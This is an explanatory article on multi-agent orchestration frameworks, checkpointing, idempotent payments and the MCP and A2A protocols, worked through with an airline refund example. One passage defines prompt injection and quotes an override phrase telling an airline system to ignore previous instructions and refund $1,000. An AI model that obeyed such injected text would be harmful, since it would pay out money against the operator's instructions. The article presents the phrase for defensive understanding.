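# Multi-agent orchestration frameworks and the verification of tool-using AI agents

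## Agents, tools and orchestration: the basic terms

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. On its own, it can explain how to cancel a flight booking but can't change the booking in the airline's database. An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out through a tool (a function such as a database lookup), and the model reads the result before choosing again. An orchestration framework is a software library that runs such agents and controls which step or agent comes next and what information it receives. By late 2025, businesses were using agents mainly for programming and customer support.

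These terms have no settled definitions. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Building effective agents*, complains that most people who use the word "agent" assume that everybody else shares their definition. *The Evolution of Tool Use in LLM Agents*, a survey by Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), finds that "tool calling", "workflow execution" and "orchestration" are used just as loosely. This makes an agent's conduct harder to check. A rule like "the agent must look before it cancels" means little until we know what counts as the agent and where a record would show the looking and the cancelling.

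### How text becomes action

Before an airline's AI agent can handle a customer's request to cancel a booking and refund it, a developer writes a list of tools for the agent. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which lists the arguments the tool accepts and their types. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI's software inserts these definitions into the system message (the standing instructions at the start of the model's input) in a syntax the model was trained on. The model therefore receives each tool as a few lines of text, which take up room in the context (everything the model can read at once) and which the developer pays for as input.

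Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes the next steps. The model generates a tool call, a structured request containing a function's name and arguments in JSON, a plain notation for labelled data. Here the request might contain the function name get_reservation and the booking number RES123. Generation then stops, and a label in the response gives tool use as the reason. The airline's program reads the request, runs the function against the database and receives a record. It then sends the model a new input containing the original messages, the model's request and the record, with an identifier that links the record to the request. The model generates again, and the program repeats these steps if the result is another tool call. The loop ends when the model generates an ordinary reply, which the customer reads.

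"The model never runs anything on its own," as Anthropic puts it. It receives only the function's schema and the result, never the code. For web search and a few other tools, the provider runs the code on its own servers, and several rounds of the loop can pass there before the developer receives anything. When the airline's program runs a tool, it can refuse each request before anything happens, but when the provider runs the tool, the developer usually sees the request only afterwards, together with the result.

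A tool call can be correctly formatted and still be a mistake. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes calls adhere to a schema, but this doesn't establish whether a particular booking should be cancelled. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates an airline where one language model plays the customer and an agent serves it under a written policy. The functions enforce some of the policy, such as by returning an error when a payment method isn't in the customer's profile. But the cancellation function accepts calls whether or not the conditions for cancelling are met, and the policy requires the agent to check them first.

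Xu and colleagues write the loop in a compact form. At step *t* the model draws an action from a probability distribution that depends on the history so far, *h*, and on any stored memory, *m*:

*a*ₜ ~ π(· | *h*ₜ, *m*ₜ)

The action is either a pair (*d*, *u*), meaning tool *d* with arguments *u*, or Finish(*y*), which ends the run with answer *y*. Running a tool is a second operation:

Exec(*d*, *u*; *s*) → (*f*, *s*′)

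It takes the state *s* of the outside world and returns some feedback *f* and a possibly changed state *s*′. The model samples its action, so the same history can lead to different actions on different runs. The first formula does not include *s*, so the model's information about the database comes only from its tools and messages, and may be incomplete or out of date.

A trace is the record of an agent's run. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system for keeping agents within written rules, defines it as the sequence of tools invoked, with their arguments and results. That is enough to check many rules, but not all. In the retail half of τ-bench, an agent that processes a return without the customer's explicit confirmation breaks the policy, but Yao and colleagues point out that it may still leave the database in the correct state. The list of tool calls would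 also look correct. Only the messages show that the agent didn't ask the customer, so a full trace is the ordered record of messages, tool calls and results.

### Agents and workflows

Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a December 2024 essay, distinguishes agents from workflows. In a workflow, the developer's code fixes the paths that models and tools can follow, while in an agent, the model directs the process and decides which tools to use.

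An airline could handle cancellations with either a workflow or an agent. In the workflow, the model reads the customer's message and extracts the booking number. Code then looks up the booking, checks whether the customer has flown any of it, and cancels or declines. The model might extract the wrong number, but it can't cancel before the check because the program contains no such path. An agent given the same functions can call them in any order, including a wrong one, but it can also cope when the customer turns out to have two bookings or decides halfway through that a later flight would do. Anthropic similarly describes the choice as a trade-off between predictability and flexibility.

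The distinction between workflows and agents is not always clear. In one pattern from the same essay, a central model breaks a task into subtasks, passes them to worker models and combines their results. Anthropic classifies this as a workflow but stresses that the central model, not a developer, determines the subtasks. By the essay's own definition, the pattern looks like a mixture, because code fixes the sequence of splitting, delegating and combining, while the model decides what the subtasks are. It is probably better to ask whether a developer or a model chose each step than to classify whole systems as one or the other.

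Other manuals also use "workflow" in a wider sense. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* defines a workflow as any sequence of steps that serves the user's goal, and an agent as something that carries out workflows, so the two terms are not opposites. The narrower sense is more useful for checking because a developer can list the paths in such a workflow before it runs, but can't list paths that a model will choose later.

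### One agent with many tools, or several agents

A system is multi-agent when its agents have separate instructions or separate contexts while they work on connected tasks. This does not depend on the number of models or tools, since three agents can run on the same model and one agent can have many tools. *Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces the tool list of the airline agent in τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. That single agent has fourteen tools for working on bookings, including tools for cancelling a reservation, looking up a flight's status and sending a compensation certificate. The fourteenth tool transfers the customer to a human employee, so the system still has only one agent after the handover.

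OpenAI describes two main ways for agents to share a task. In a handoff, one agent transfers control to another. OpenAI's own framework implements handoffs as tools. When a model calls the handoff function, the software starts the second agent and gives it the latest state of the conversation. In the other approach, a manager agent stays in control, calls specialised agents as tools and receives their answers.

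The distinction is harder to see with a manager, because a call to a refund agent looks the same in its context as a call to a refund function. A function runs the code its author wrote, whereas a refund agent runs its own loop, under its own instructions, and chooses its own tool calls. This makes the system multi-agent. Anyone who reads only the manager's part of the trace will see one request and one answer, even though the refund agent may have taken a dozen steps.

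### Planning and orchestration

A model often generates a plan before its first tool call, such as to look up a booking, check the flights, cancel the booking and issue a refund. The plan becomes part of the model's context, which makes later steps more likely to follow that order but doesn't guarantee it. Orchestration is done by a program outside the model, which controls which agent runs, what part of the conversation it receives and what happens when it stops. For example, the code can start the refund agent only after the cancellation function returns success, regardless of any model's plan.

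The literature also uses "orchestration" inconsistently. Xu and colleagues use "multi-tool orchestration" to mean a model choosing one tool call after another, which is closer to planning. SOTERIA, a system by He and colleagues, falls between planning and orchestration. A model writes a plan in a small formal language, and a program checks the plan before any tool runs. By default, the model that then does the work receives the plan only as guidance and remains free to choose its tools. In strict mode, the software permits only the moves the plan allows, which makes the plan a form of orchestration.

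### Agents before language models

Message-passing programs called agents long predate language models. In 1990 Yoav Shoham, at Stanford, proposed agent-oriented programming, in which each agent's state consists of such things as beliefs, commitments and capabilities, and its messages come in set types: inform, request, offer, promise, decline. The agent communication languages that followed, KQML and later FIPA-ACL (from a standards body, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents), fixed the types of message and their meanings. They drew on the philosophical theory of speech acts, which treats asking or promising as a kind of action. The receiver could understand a message's content only if the designers had given both sides a shared ontology, an agreed vocabulary for the things in their domain. Agents built on language models mostly skip that agreement and exchange ordinary sentences.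 This makes them far easier to connect, but a "promise" from one no longer has a defined meaning that the other is bound to apply. Their own recent predecessors include MRKL, TALM, Toolformer and ReAct, which, according to Xu and colleagues, taught models to recognise a single intent and format the matching request correctly.

### The airline example

Suppose the airline divides the customer's request among three agents. A triage agent reads incoming messages and hands each one to the right specialist. A cancellation agent can look up a booking, check whether the customer has flown any of its flights, and cancel it. A refund agent can look up a booking and issue a refund. The agents must follow three rules.

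1. An agent may cancel a booking only after a check has confirmed that the customer has flown none of its flights.
2. The amount of a refund must come from the reservation record.
3. A refund above $500 needs a person's approval.

He and colleagues derived the first two rules from the τ²-bench airline policy and stated them exactly. Rule 1 requires that, for every call that cancels a reservation, an earlier call checks the flown status of the same reservation and returns "none flown". A check on the customer's other booking doesn't count. However, the rule doesn't limit how much earlier the check can be, so a check from the day before would satisfy the formula even if the plane has left since. Rule 2 requires that, for every refund, there is a lookup of the same reservation whose result flows into the amount paid.

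Rule 3 is invented for this example, but it is in the spirit of OpenAI's advice to rate each tool by its risk, including financial impact, and to let a high rating trigger a pause. The rule doesn't specify whether a person must approve when two passengers on one booking get separate refunds of $280 each, and a program that enforces it will need an answer.

Say the booking is RES123, bought this morning by credit card for $420, with no flight flown. The purchase date matters because the τ-bench policy lets any customer cancel within 24 hours of booking. The customer asks for cancellation and refund, gives a change of plan as the reason, and confirms. Leaving out the messages, a correct trace runs like this:

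| Step | Agent | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Triage | hand off RES123 to the cancellation agent | control passes |
| 2 | Cancellation | get_reservation(RES123) | booked today, $420, credit card |
| 3 | Cancellation | check_no_flown(RES123) | true |
| 4 | Cancellation | cancel_reservation(RES123, "change of plan") | cancelled |
| 5 | Cancellation | hand off RES123 to the refund agent | control passes |
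| 6 | Refund | get_reservation(RES123) | cancelled, $420, credit card |
| 7 | Refund | refund_reservation(RES123, $420, credit card) | refund confirmed |

Step 3 comes before step 4 and concerns the same booking, so Rule 1 holds. Rule 3 doesn't apply at $420. The table isn't enough to judge Rule 2. The figure in step 7 matches the record in step 6, but if the customer had also written "I paid $420" and the refund agent had copied the number from that message, the agent would have broken the rule and the table would be identical. Telling the two runs apart requires the number's provenance, a record of which earlier inputs influenced it, and an ordinary trace does not contain that.

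The model receives customers' messages and database records in the same context as the airline's instructions, which makes prompt injection possible. In a prompt injection, someone places text in material an agent reads, and the agent treats that text as an instruction. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents* defines it as untrusted text that attempts to override the instructions to the AI. OpenAI's practical guide gives an example that would apply to this airline, a message telling the system to ignore all previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender's account.

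## How orchestration frameworks run a group of agents

The airline needs a program to run its three agents. The program has to start the cancellation agent when the triage agent finishes, pass on the booking number, keep the case open while an employee considers a large refund, and resume it if the server restarts in the meantime. The airline's developers could write it themselves. Microsoft's *Agent Framework’s Orchestration Patterns Reach 1.0* (2026) describes coordination as something many multi-agent applications otherwise rebuild: choosing the next agent, carrying state between turns, noticing stalls and deciding when the work is finished.

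Frameworks typically supply six services. Control flow determines which step runs next. Shared state is the data that the steps have in common, such as the booking number and the price. Delegation lets one agent give another a task. Persistence saves copies of the run, called checkpoints, so that it can resume from them. An approval pause stops the run until a person answers. Tracing records what happens during the run. The frameworks differ most in control flow, so it makes sense to compare them by what decides the next step.

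### Graphs with shared state

LangGraph, an open-source library from the company LangChain, represents a run as a graph. According to LangChain's *Graph API*, nodes are functions that read the shared state, do some work and return updates, while edges determine which node comes next. A node can contain a whole agent or a few lines of ordinary code. A normal edge always leads to the same node, while a conditional edge is a function that reads the state and returns the name of the next node. Edges can also lead back to earlier nodes, so a graph can loop. By default, LangGraph stops a run with an error after 10,007 rounds, so a graph that calls a model in every round could make more than 10,000 calls before it stops.

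The state consists of named slots, usually with types, so that *amount* must be a number and *booking_id* must be text. Each slot has a reducer, a function that combines the slot's current value with an update:

new value = *r*(current value, update)

The default reducer returns the update, so a new value replaces the old one. A slot for messages would instead have a reducer that appends the update to a list.

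LangGraph runs in rounds called super-steps, a scheme it takes from Pregel, Google's system for processing large graphs. In each round, according to LangChain, the library selects the nodes whose inputs have changed, runs them all in parallel, and merges their updates into the state. A node can't read what other nodes write during the same round. The run ends when there are no more nodes to run.

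This affects rules like the airline's $500 approval limit. Suppose two passengers on one booking get refunds of $280 each, and the graph handles both in the same round. A slot called *refunded* has a reducer that adds the amounts. Before paying, each branch reads *refunded* as 0, adds its own $280 and gets a total below the limit. After the round, the slot holds $560, and both payments have gone out. If the limit covers the whole booking, a node has to add the two amounts in a round before the payments.

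A node can also determine which node runs next by returning a Command, an object that contains a state update and a destination. LangChain warns against combining this with fixed edges from the same node, because the Command adds a route without removing the existing ones. If a node returns a Command to go to the decline node but also has a fixed edge to the payment node, both the decline and payment nodes run.

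### Conversations and teams

AutoGen, from Microsoft Research, organised the work of its agents as a conversation. In its group chat, the agents shared one transcript, and a rule selected the next speaker after each message. The rule could be a fixed rotation, a function written by the developer, or a model that read the transcript and named an agent. Microsoft (2025) lists debate and reflection among the other patterns AutoGen supported.

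A group chat is convenient when nobody knows the right order of work in advance, such as when one agent drafts a report and another criticises it. It is a poor fit for the airline because the chat itself wouldn't prevent the refund agent from going before the cancellation agent, although a model that selects speakers would probably choose the right order.

In CrewAI, another open-source framework, the developer defines a team of agents by giving each one a role, a goal and a backstory, which become part of its instructions. The developer also lists the tasks and the expected output of each. In the sequential process, the tasks run in the listed order and earlier outputs become context for later tasks. In the hierarchical process, a manager agent assigns the tasks and reviews the results. A role such as "refund specialist" influences what the model does, but the agent's tool list determines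 whether it can cancel a booking.

Microsoft's current framework includes a pattern called Magentic, which uses a more elaborate manager. The manager turns the task into a plan, assigns work to specialists, checks a progress ledger after each round, and revises the plan when the team stops making progress. Microsoft writes that "everything between the goal and the answer is the manager's call." Its example limits the team to ten rounds, three stalls and two resets. These limits cap how long the team can work, but they don't prevent it from paying a refund in round two and checking the booking in round three.

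### Handoffs and managers

The OpenAI Agents SDK (software development kit, a set of code for building programs) provides agents, two ways for them to delegate work, and guardrails, which check an agent's inputs and outputs. OpenAI calls it a production-ready upgrade of Swarm, an earlier experiment. It has no graph, so the order in which agents run depends on the calls their models make and the ordinary Python code the developer writes around them.

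After a handoff, the refund agent answers the customer directly, and the triage agent doesn't run again unless another agent hands the conversation back. A manager stays in control, so it can try another specialist if it picks the wrong one. If the triage agent picks the wrong specialist, the customer may be stuck there unless that specialist can also hand off the conversation.

The two designs also give the specialist different information. With a handoff, the refund agent normally receives the earlier conversation, which may include the reservation record but also any injected instructions. A manager might send only "refund $420 for RES123". This keeps the customer's text away from the refund agent but omits where the amount came from, which Rule 2 depends on. In either design, it is probably safest for the refund agent to look up the amount itself.

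OpenAI's guardrails can run in parallel with the agent and stop it as soon as a check fails. This saves time, but the agent may already have called a tool by then. If the tool makes a payment, the check has to finish before the agent calls it.

### The frameworks in 2026

In October 2025 Microsoft announced that it would combine AutoGen with Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for connecting models to business software, in a new Microsoft Agent Framework. AutoGen had passed events between agents. According to Microsoft, the new framework runs agents with a typed graph that supports checkpoints and pauses, and group chat becomes one pattern on top of it. Microsoft said in the announcement that the framework doesn't replace the older two, but also that most investment is now going into it. In VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*, Microsoft says more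 clearly that both older projects stay in maintenance mode, with bug fixes and security patches but no new features. *Microsoft Ships Agent Framework 1.0* reports the same status in 2026.

Version 1.0 appeared on 3 April 2026. Microsoft (2026) described five patterns as stable at that point (sequential, concurrent, handoff, group chat and Magentic), although the Python package containing them did not reach 1.0.0 until 8 July. Later in July, Microsoft released a stable version of declarative workflows, which let developers describe how agents coordinate in a separate text file that colleagues can review without reading the program.

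All five patterns produce ordinary graph workflows. A group chat in Agent Framework is a graph with a rule for choosing speakers, and a developer can use it as one part of a larger process with fixed steps. LangChain similarly publishes add-on libraries for supervisors and for swarms, in which agents hand control to each other. Designs that began as competing products are becoming options within the same product.

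The OpenAI SDK is still below version 1.0, with version 0.24.0 released in October 2026. It now includes sandbox agents, which work on files and run commands in a container. Google's Agent Development Kit, first released in 2025, combines fixed sequences, parallel branches and loops with agents that can transfer control themselves. Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK packages the loop behind Claude Code, its programming agent. The main agent can start subagents with separate contexts and receive their results, so it is a manager in the sense above. Agent Framework can run Claude Code as one agent among several, in a preview feature.

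### A cancellation in a graph

In the pseudocode below, the airline's three agents handle the conversation with the customer, and ordinary code makes the cancellation and payment calls, the only two that change anything. The nodes come first, then the edges.

```
state: booking_id, reason, record, amount, approved,
       none_flown, cancellation_id, receipt

triage        agent: find out what the customer wants
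cancellation  agent: settle booking_id and reason, get a yes
look_up       record = get_reservation(booking_id)
              amount = record.price
approve       approved = interrupt("Refund?", booking_id, amount)
check         none_flown = check_no_flown(booking_id)
cancel        cancellation_id = cancel_reservation(booking_id, reason)
pay           receipt = refund_reservation(booking_id, amount, record.card)
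refund        agent: explain the refund to the customer
decline       agent: explain the refusal to the customer

START   -> triage -> cancellation -> look_up
look_up -> approve   if amount > 500, otherwise check
approve -> check     if approved,     otherwise decline
check   -> cancel    if none_flown,   otherwise decline
cancel  -> pay -> refund -> END
decline -> END
```

The only edge into *cancel* comes from *check*, so the graph has no path that cancels a booking without checking it (Rule 1). Code copies the amount from the record, so a customer can't change the payment by writing "I paid $900", as long as no other node changes the slot (Rule 2). The conditional edge after *look_up* sends large refunds to a person (Rule 3).

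Approval has to come before the cancellation, because an employee who refused afterwards would leave the customer with neither a flight nor a refund. The check that nobody has flown has to come after the approval, because the pause can last indefinitely. An employee might answer the next morning, when the plane has already left, and a check from before the pause would still show that nobody had flown.

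Suppose a customer wants to cancel booking RES456, bought this morning for $780. The first three nodes run, and the edge after *look_up* leads to *approve*, where the function *interrupt* raises an exception that stops the node. LangGraph catches the exception, saves the state under the run's thread identifier, and returns the approval question to the airline's program, which displays it to an employee. No process needs to keep running while the employee decides. When the employee answers, the program starts the graph again with the answer and the same identifier. LangGraph loads the saved state and runs *approve* again from its first line. This time *interrupt* returns the answer, and the run continues to *check*.

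Because the node starts again from the beginning, any code before the pause runs twice. In an example from LangChain's *Interrupts*, a node creates an audit record and then asks for approval, so it creates a duplicate record when the run resumes. LangChain advises putting such actions after the pause or in a separate node.

Other mistakes can prevent the pause entirely. *interrupt* pauses the run by raising an exception. If a developer wraps it in code that catches every exception, perhaps to stop a network error from crashing the program, that code catches this one too, and the node carries on without an answer. LangGraph also passes the answer on unchecked unless the developer declares a typed response, which LangGraph then validates. LangChain's sample code proceeds if the answer counts as true, and Python counts any non-empty text as true, so without that validation an employee's typed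 "no" would approve the refund.

The program can also change during the pause. A resumed run uses the saved state but the current version of the graph. If the airline raises its limit or rewrites the *pay* node overnight, a run approved before the change continues with the new version.

### A refund paid twice

Suppose the employee approves, the check succeeds, and the *cancel* node finishes. LangGraph saves a checkpoint. The *pay* node then sends its request, the payment service refunds $780, and the airline's server loses power before the node returns the receipt.

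The latest checkpoint was saved after the cancellation. When the airline restarts the run, LangGraph loads that checkpoint and starts *pay* from the beginning, so the customer receives another $780. This is the documented behavior. LangChain's *Durable execution* defines durable execution as saving progress at key points so that a process can later resume "exactly where it left off", but it also explains that a graph resumes from the beginning of the node that stopped. If the power had failed a second earlier, before the payment, running the node again would have been correct. The checkpoint would have been identical, so the airline cannot tell from it whether the payment was made.

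LangGraph has three durability modes, and none of them solves the problem. "Exit" saves only when the run finishes, fails with an error or pauses, "async" saves while the next step is already running, and "sync" saves before the next step starts. Even with "sync", there is a moment after the money moves when no record of it exists. LangChain also recommends wrapping each outside action in a task, whose result LangGraph stores separately so that a resumed node can skip it. This prevents a repeat payment when the payment finished but a later line of the same node failed. A task that started but didn't complete still runs again, so tasks reduce the risk without removing it. LangChain warns that with LangGraph's in-memory checkpoints, the restart would erase the whole run.

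A database can avoid such gaps by grouping changes so that either all of them happen or none do. But the payment service's records are in another company's database. *Idempotency keys* calls a change to an outside system a foreign state mutation and points out that a program is committed once it has made the first one, since it can't roll back somebody else's system.

The remedy is an idempotency key, a unique label that the program sends with the request. The payment service stores the label together with the outcome. If a second request arrives with the same label, the service returns the stored outcome and moves no money. The *pay* node changes only slightly:

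```
pay   key = "refund/" + booking_id + "/" + cancellation_id
      receipt = refund_reservation(booking_id, amount, record.card, key)
```

After the power failure, the node calculates the same key from the same checkpoint, sends it, and receives the receipt for the first payment, so running the node twice has the same result as running it once.

The key has to stay the same across attempts. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, lists changing the key on every retry as a common mistake, because the service then treats each attempt as a new request. The key would change if the *pay* node generated it randomly, and might change if a model wrote it. A random key is fine if an earlier node creates it and a checkpoint saves it before the payment.

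The key also has to identify the payment precisely. If two passengers on a booking are each owed $280 and the key contains only the booking number, the service treats the second refund as a repeat of the first and pays only one passenger. If an agent chooses the amount inside the node, it might request $780 on the first run and $750 on the second, under the same key. UT Austin's *Web service coordination* recommends stopping and reporting any mismatch between an earlier action and the current plan. That seems right here, since neither the framework nor the service can determine which amount the airline intended.

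If a service doesn't accept keys, the *pay* node can check with the service whether a refund for this cancellation already exists before it pays. This prevents a second refund after the power failure, but if two copies of the run are active at once, both might check, find no refund and pay.

The same error can occur without a crash, because frameworks also repeat steps that fail. LangGraph's standard retry policy repeats a node after a connection error (Long and Runkle, 2026, *Fault Tolerance in LangGraph*). If the connection breaks after the payment service has made a payment but before its response arrives, the retry makes the payment again.

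Long and Runkle's example is a graph that reserves a seat, charges the customer and issues a ticket. If a step still fails after its retries, another node undoes the completed steps in reverse order, a technique called a saga. Long and Runkle note that the failed step needs undoing too, because it may have taken effect. Their sample code doesn't do this, because it records a failed payment as "FAILED:process_payment" while the node that issues refunds looks for "process_payment". A customer whose payment went through just before the connection broke would have no ticket and no refund.

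### Frameworks and durable workflow engines

Companies needed long-running processes to survive crashes well before they had agents. A durable workflow engine such as Temporal makes this possible for any program, whether or not it contains a model. The developer splits the program into a workflow, which decides what happens next, and activities, which interact with the outside world. The engine records each activity's result. After a crash, it reruns the workflow code from the start, using the recorded results instead of repeating the completed activities. The workflow code must therefore be deterministic, meaning that the same recorded results always lead to the same decisions.

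Orchestration frameworks have components for working with models, such as message histories, tool schemas and handoffs, that workflow engines lack, but workflow engines are better at recovery. LangGraph saves a run's state, but if the process dies, a program outside the library has to detect this and restart the run with the right thread identifier. Temporal keeps its own queue of work, so another machine can take over the run.

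Developers can combine the two with Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, a pre-release plugin that runs the nodes of a LangGraph graph under Temporal. The developer must mark each node as an activity or as part of the workflow, or the plugin raises an error. Nodes that call models or databases must be activities. The functions behind conditional edges always run in the workflow and must be deterministic, so any model call that chooses the route must happen in a node, where Temporal records the result. Temporal also handles retries and durability, so the plugin rejects LangGraph's own retry settings and needs only in-memory checkpoints.

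This change doesn't prevent the double refund. When an activity fails partway through, Temporal runs its function again from scratch, and if the *pay* node had already paid, it pays again. According to AWS's documentation on durable steps, an interrupted step runs again under at-least-once execution, the default. Under at-most-once execution, it doesn't run again within the same attempt, but a retry policy can still start another attempt. A developer who wants at most one payment therefore has to choose at-most-once and switch off retries. After the power failure, someone then has to find out whether the customer was paid. An idempotency key avoids this choice because it lets the engine safely repeat the request until it gets an answer.

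### Which services help with later checks

Fixed control flow probably helps the most. A developer can list the edges of the airline's graph and look for a path that reaches *cancel* without passing *check*. LangGraph's own test before a run covers only structural faults, such as nodes that nothing leads to. The list of edges may also be incomplete if nodes choose their own successors. Developers can declare such a node's possible destinations, but LangChain presents the declaration as a way to draw the graph correctly, so a drawing may lack a route that a run can take. A group chat has hardly any structure to list, since any agent might speak after any other.

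A rule that refers to a typed value, such as "the refund must equal *amount*", is easier to test than a statement about a conversation. But the type shows only that the amount is a number. LangGraph lets any node write to any slot, even one outside the node's declared inputs, so an agent that parses the customer's messages could overwrite *amount* with $900. To confirm Rule 2, a reviewer would have to read every node that might write to the slot, or compare the checkpoints to find the round in which the value changed.

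An approval pause creates an event that a reviewer can look for, but the event doesn't show who answered, because LangGraph accepts the answer from whichever program resumes the run. The airline has to record who answered and what they saw. LangChain's examples also let the person answering edit a tool call before it runs. The record then needs both the proposed call and the edited one.

Delegation, retries and stall detection mostly help a run finish, whether or not the result is correct. Retries can repeat a mistake, and delegation can make checking harder unless the framework also records the specialist agent's run.

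Checkpoints preserve the state before and after each round, so a reviewer can reconstruct what *check* found before *cancel* ran. They don't show what happened inside a node, where an agent might have made a dozen tool calls. After the double refund, the final checkpoint contains one receipt for $780 and looks like the result of a correct run. The trace may contain an unfinished call from the first attempt, if the server sent it before losing power. Only the payment service's records are certain to show both refunds.

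## How frameworks and shared protocols reduce the work of building agents

An airline that builds its three agents with a framework can save work in three ways. Its developers don't have to write the loop, the checkpoints or the approval pause. They don't need to build their own connection to the payment company if it already offers its refund tool in a standard format. And someone who has never built an agent can start from a working example. The airline may get some of these savings without the others. A framework can save hundreds of lines of code but take weeks to learn, and a shared protocol can save an integration without making the agent any easier to debug.

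### Code not written

Wu, Bansal and colleagues, who introduced AutoGen in a 2023 paper, used it to rebuild OptiGuide, a Microsoft application that answers questions about supply chains by writing and running code. They reported that its core workflow code shrank from more than 430 lines to 100. They were measuring their own framework, however, and a second version of a program is often shorter anyway. The count also leaves out the framework's code, which a developer may have to read when something breaks. AutoGen is now in maintenance mode, so those 100 lines would need rewriting for another framework before they could use any new features.

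A framework can make standard features quick to build but slow developers down when they need something unusual. *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers can build a basic document-search feature in a few dozen lines with LangChain's ready-made components. But about 42% of developers said LangChain's nested layers slowed them down on complex or non-standard requirements. Some described cases where "a single change required traversing seven layers of code structure."

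A framework also saves little work on the basic loop, which is short. Anthropic's essay on building agents advises developers to start by calling the model directly, since many patterns take only a few lines of code. An agent with three tools that answers within seconds may not need much more than the loop. The airline gains more from a framework because an approval can take all night, and code that saves a run and resumes it correctly is much harder to write.

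### Integrations not repeated

Suppose a company has 10 applications and 40 tools, and every application needs every tool. Without a standard, each pair needs its own adapter, code that translates between the two, for a total of 10 × 40 = 400 adapters. With a standard, each application implements one side of it and each tool implements the other, for a total of 10 + 40 = 50 implementations. An eleventh application would need 40 more adapters without the standard, but only one more implementation with it.

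The saving is smaller if each application uses only some of the tools. If the ten applications use four tools each, they need 40 adapters, fewer than the 50 implementations the shared standard requires. At five tools each, the numbers are equal. A company with a few small agents may therefore gain nothing from implementing both sides of the standard itself, but it still gains if the toolmakers have already implemented theirs.

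The calculation also holds only if everyone uses the same standard. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (Sander, Gidey and colleagues, 2026) classifies nine open-source protocols and notes that many available solutions overlap but can't work with one another. If all 50 parties had to support two protocols, they would need 100 implementations, which is still far fewer than 400 but twice as many to maintain as with one protocol. Sander and colleagues expect several protocols to coexist in layers, because no single one is likely to be the most versatile, the most efficient and the easiest to adopt.

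### How a tool call travels through MCP

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in November 2024, is the main standard for connecting agents to tools. It has three parts. The host is the application that contains the agent. A server is a program that offers tools. A client is a component inside the host that communicates with one server. In the airline's case, the program that runs the refund agent is the host, and it might connect to one server for reservations and another for payments, with a separate client for each.

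A refund through MCP takes four steps.

1. The client sends the payment server a request called `tools/list`. The server returns the name, description and input schema of each tool.
2. The host gives these definitions to the model, which generates a tool call in the usual way.
3. The host passes the call to the client for the payment server, which sends it as a `tools/call` request.
4. The server runs the function and returns the result to the host.

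MCP standardises the exchange between client and server, so the payment company can write its server once for every host. A request to look up a booking looks like this, leaving out the details in `_meta`:

```
{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 1, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_reservation",
            "arguments": {"booking_id": "RES123"},
            "_meta": { ... }}}
```

The current version of the protocol dates from 28 July 2026. It removes the handshake that began each connection and the optional session identifier that linked later requests (Model Context Protocol, *Key Changes*, 2026). According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), each request now carries its own protocol version and client details in `_meta`, so any copy of a server can answer it. A client can still query a server's capabilities in advance, but it doesn't have to.

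A server that needs to keep state between calls can return a handle, a label that the model passes back as an argument. For example, a payment server might open a refund case, return the handle CASE-9, and require it in the next call. This probably makes runs easier to check, because the link between the two calls appears in the trace. But the model can also pass the wrong handle.

MCP doesn't remove every incompatibility. Wang and colleagues examined 399 user comments about it and found a case where a tool description of more than 1,200 characters made the chat application LibreChat fail with an error. Other users complained about prompts of roughly 11,700 tokens (the word fragments that models process), of which MCP instructions made up 40%, or nearly 4,700 tokens. Developers can connect another tool with very little work, but its description still takes up room in the model's context.

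A shared protocol also needs maintenance. MCP's July revision isn't fully backward compatible, so an old client may need an extra layer of code to work with a new server. The Agentic AI Foundation, which now governs MCP, published a guide to what implementers must change, covering state, authorisation and extensions. In the example above, an incompatible revision could affect all 50 implementations, although shared libraries would handle many of the changes.

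The foundation is a fund within the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects. Anthropic co-founded it with OpenAI and the payments company Block, and donated MCP to it in December 2025. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's development kits, four times as many as at the start of the year. The downloads show wide interest, but one automated build system can download the same kit many times a day, so the figure doesn't measure how many applications use the protocol.

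### How a task travels through A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol for communication between agents, which different companies may have built with different frameworks. For example, a customer's bank might run its own agent for disputed charges. Before paying a $780 refund, the airline's refund agent could use A2A to check with the bank's agent whether the customer has also disputed the charge, since the airline could otherwise lose the money twice.

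The airline's software first fetches the bank's agent card, a file that describes the agent's skills, address and security requirements. It then sends a message, which can be an ordinary sentence. The bank's agent can answer at once or open a task, which has an identifier and a status such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed. The airline's software can check the status later or receive updates, and it gets the results when the task finishes. This suits work that takes hours or requires asking the customer another question partway through.

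An MCP tool call names a function and gives its arguments, while an A2A message leaves the method to the receiving agent. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that A2A does not describe the tools a remote agent calls inside its own process. The airline's trace would contain the message, the status changes and the answer, but not the steps the bank's agent took. A manager agent's trace has the same gap when it calls a specialist, but the airline can also record the specialist's run, which it can't do for the bank's agent.

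The bank could also offer the same agent as a tool on an MCP server. A developer who wants to know whether such a tool uses a model to make decisions has to ask the company that runs it.

Google launched A2A in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) announced a project to host it that June. IBM merged its competing Agent Communication Protocol into A2A in August. Version 1.0, the first stable specification, followed in March 2026 and added signed agent cards, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations*. A2A has since moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, so one body now governs both protocols.

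### Descriptions and cards as claims

MCP delivers a tool's description to the host, but it doesn't check whether the description is true. Suppose the description of check_no_flown is "returns true if the customer has flown none of the flights", but the tool's code reads a copy of the database from the previous night. If the customer flew this morning, the tool still returns true. The agent then cancels the booking, and the trace satisfies Rule 1 because a check came before the cancellation and returned true. The fault is in the tool, and nobody could find it from the trace alone.

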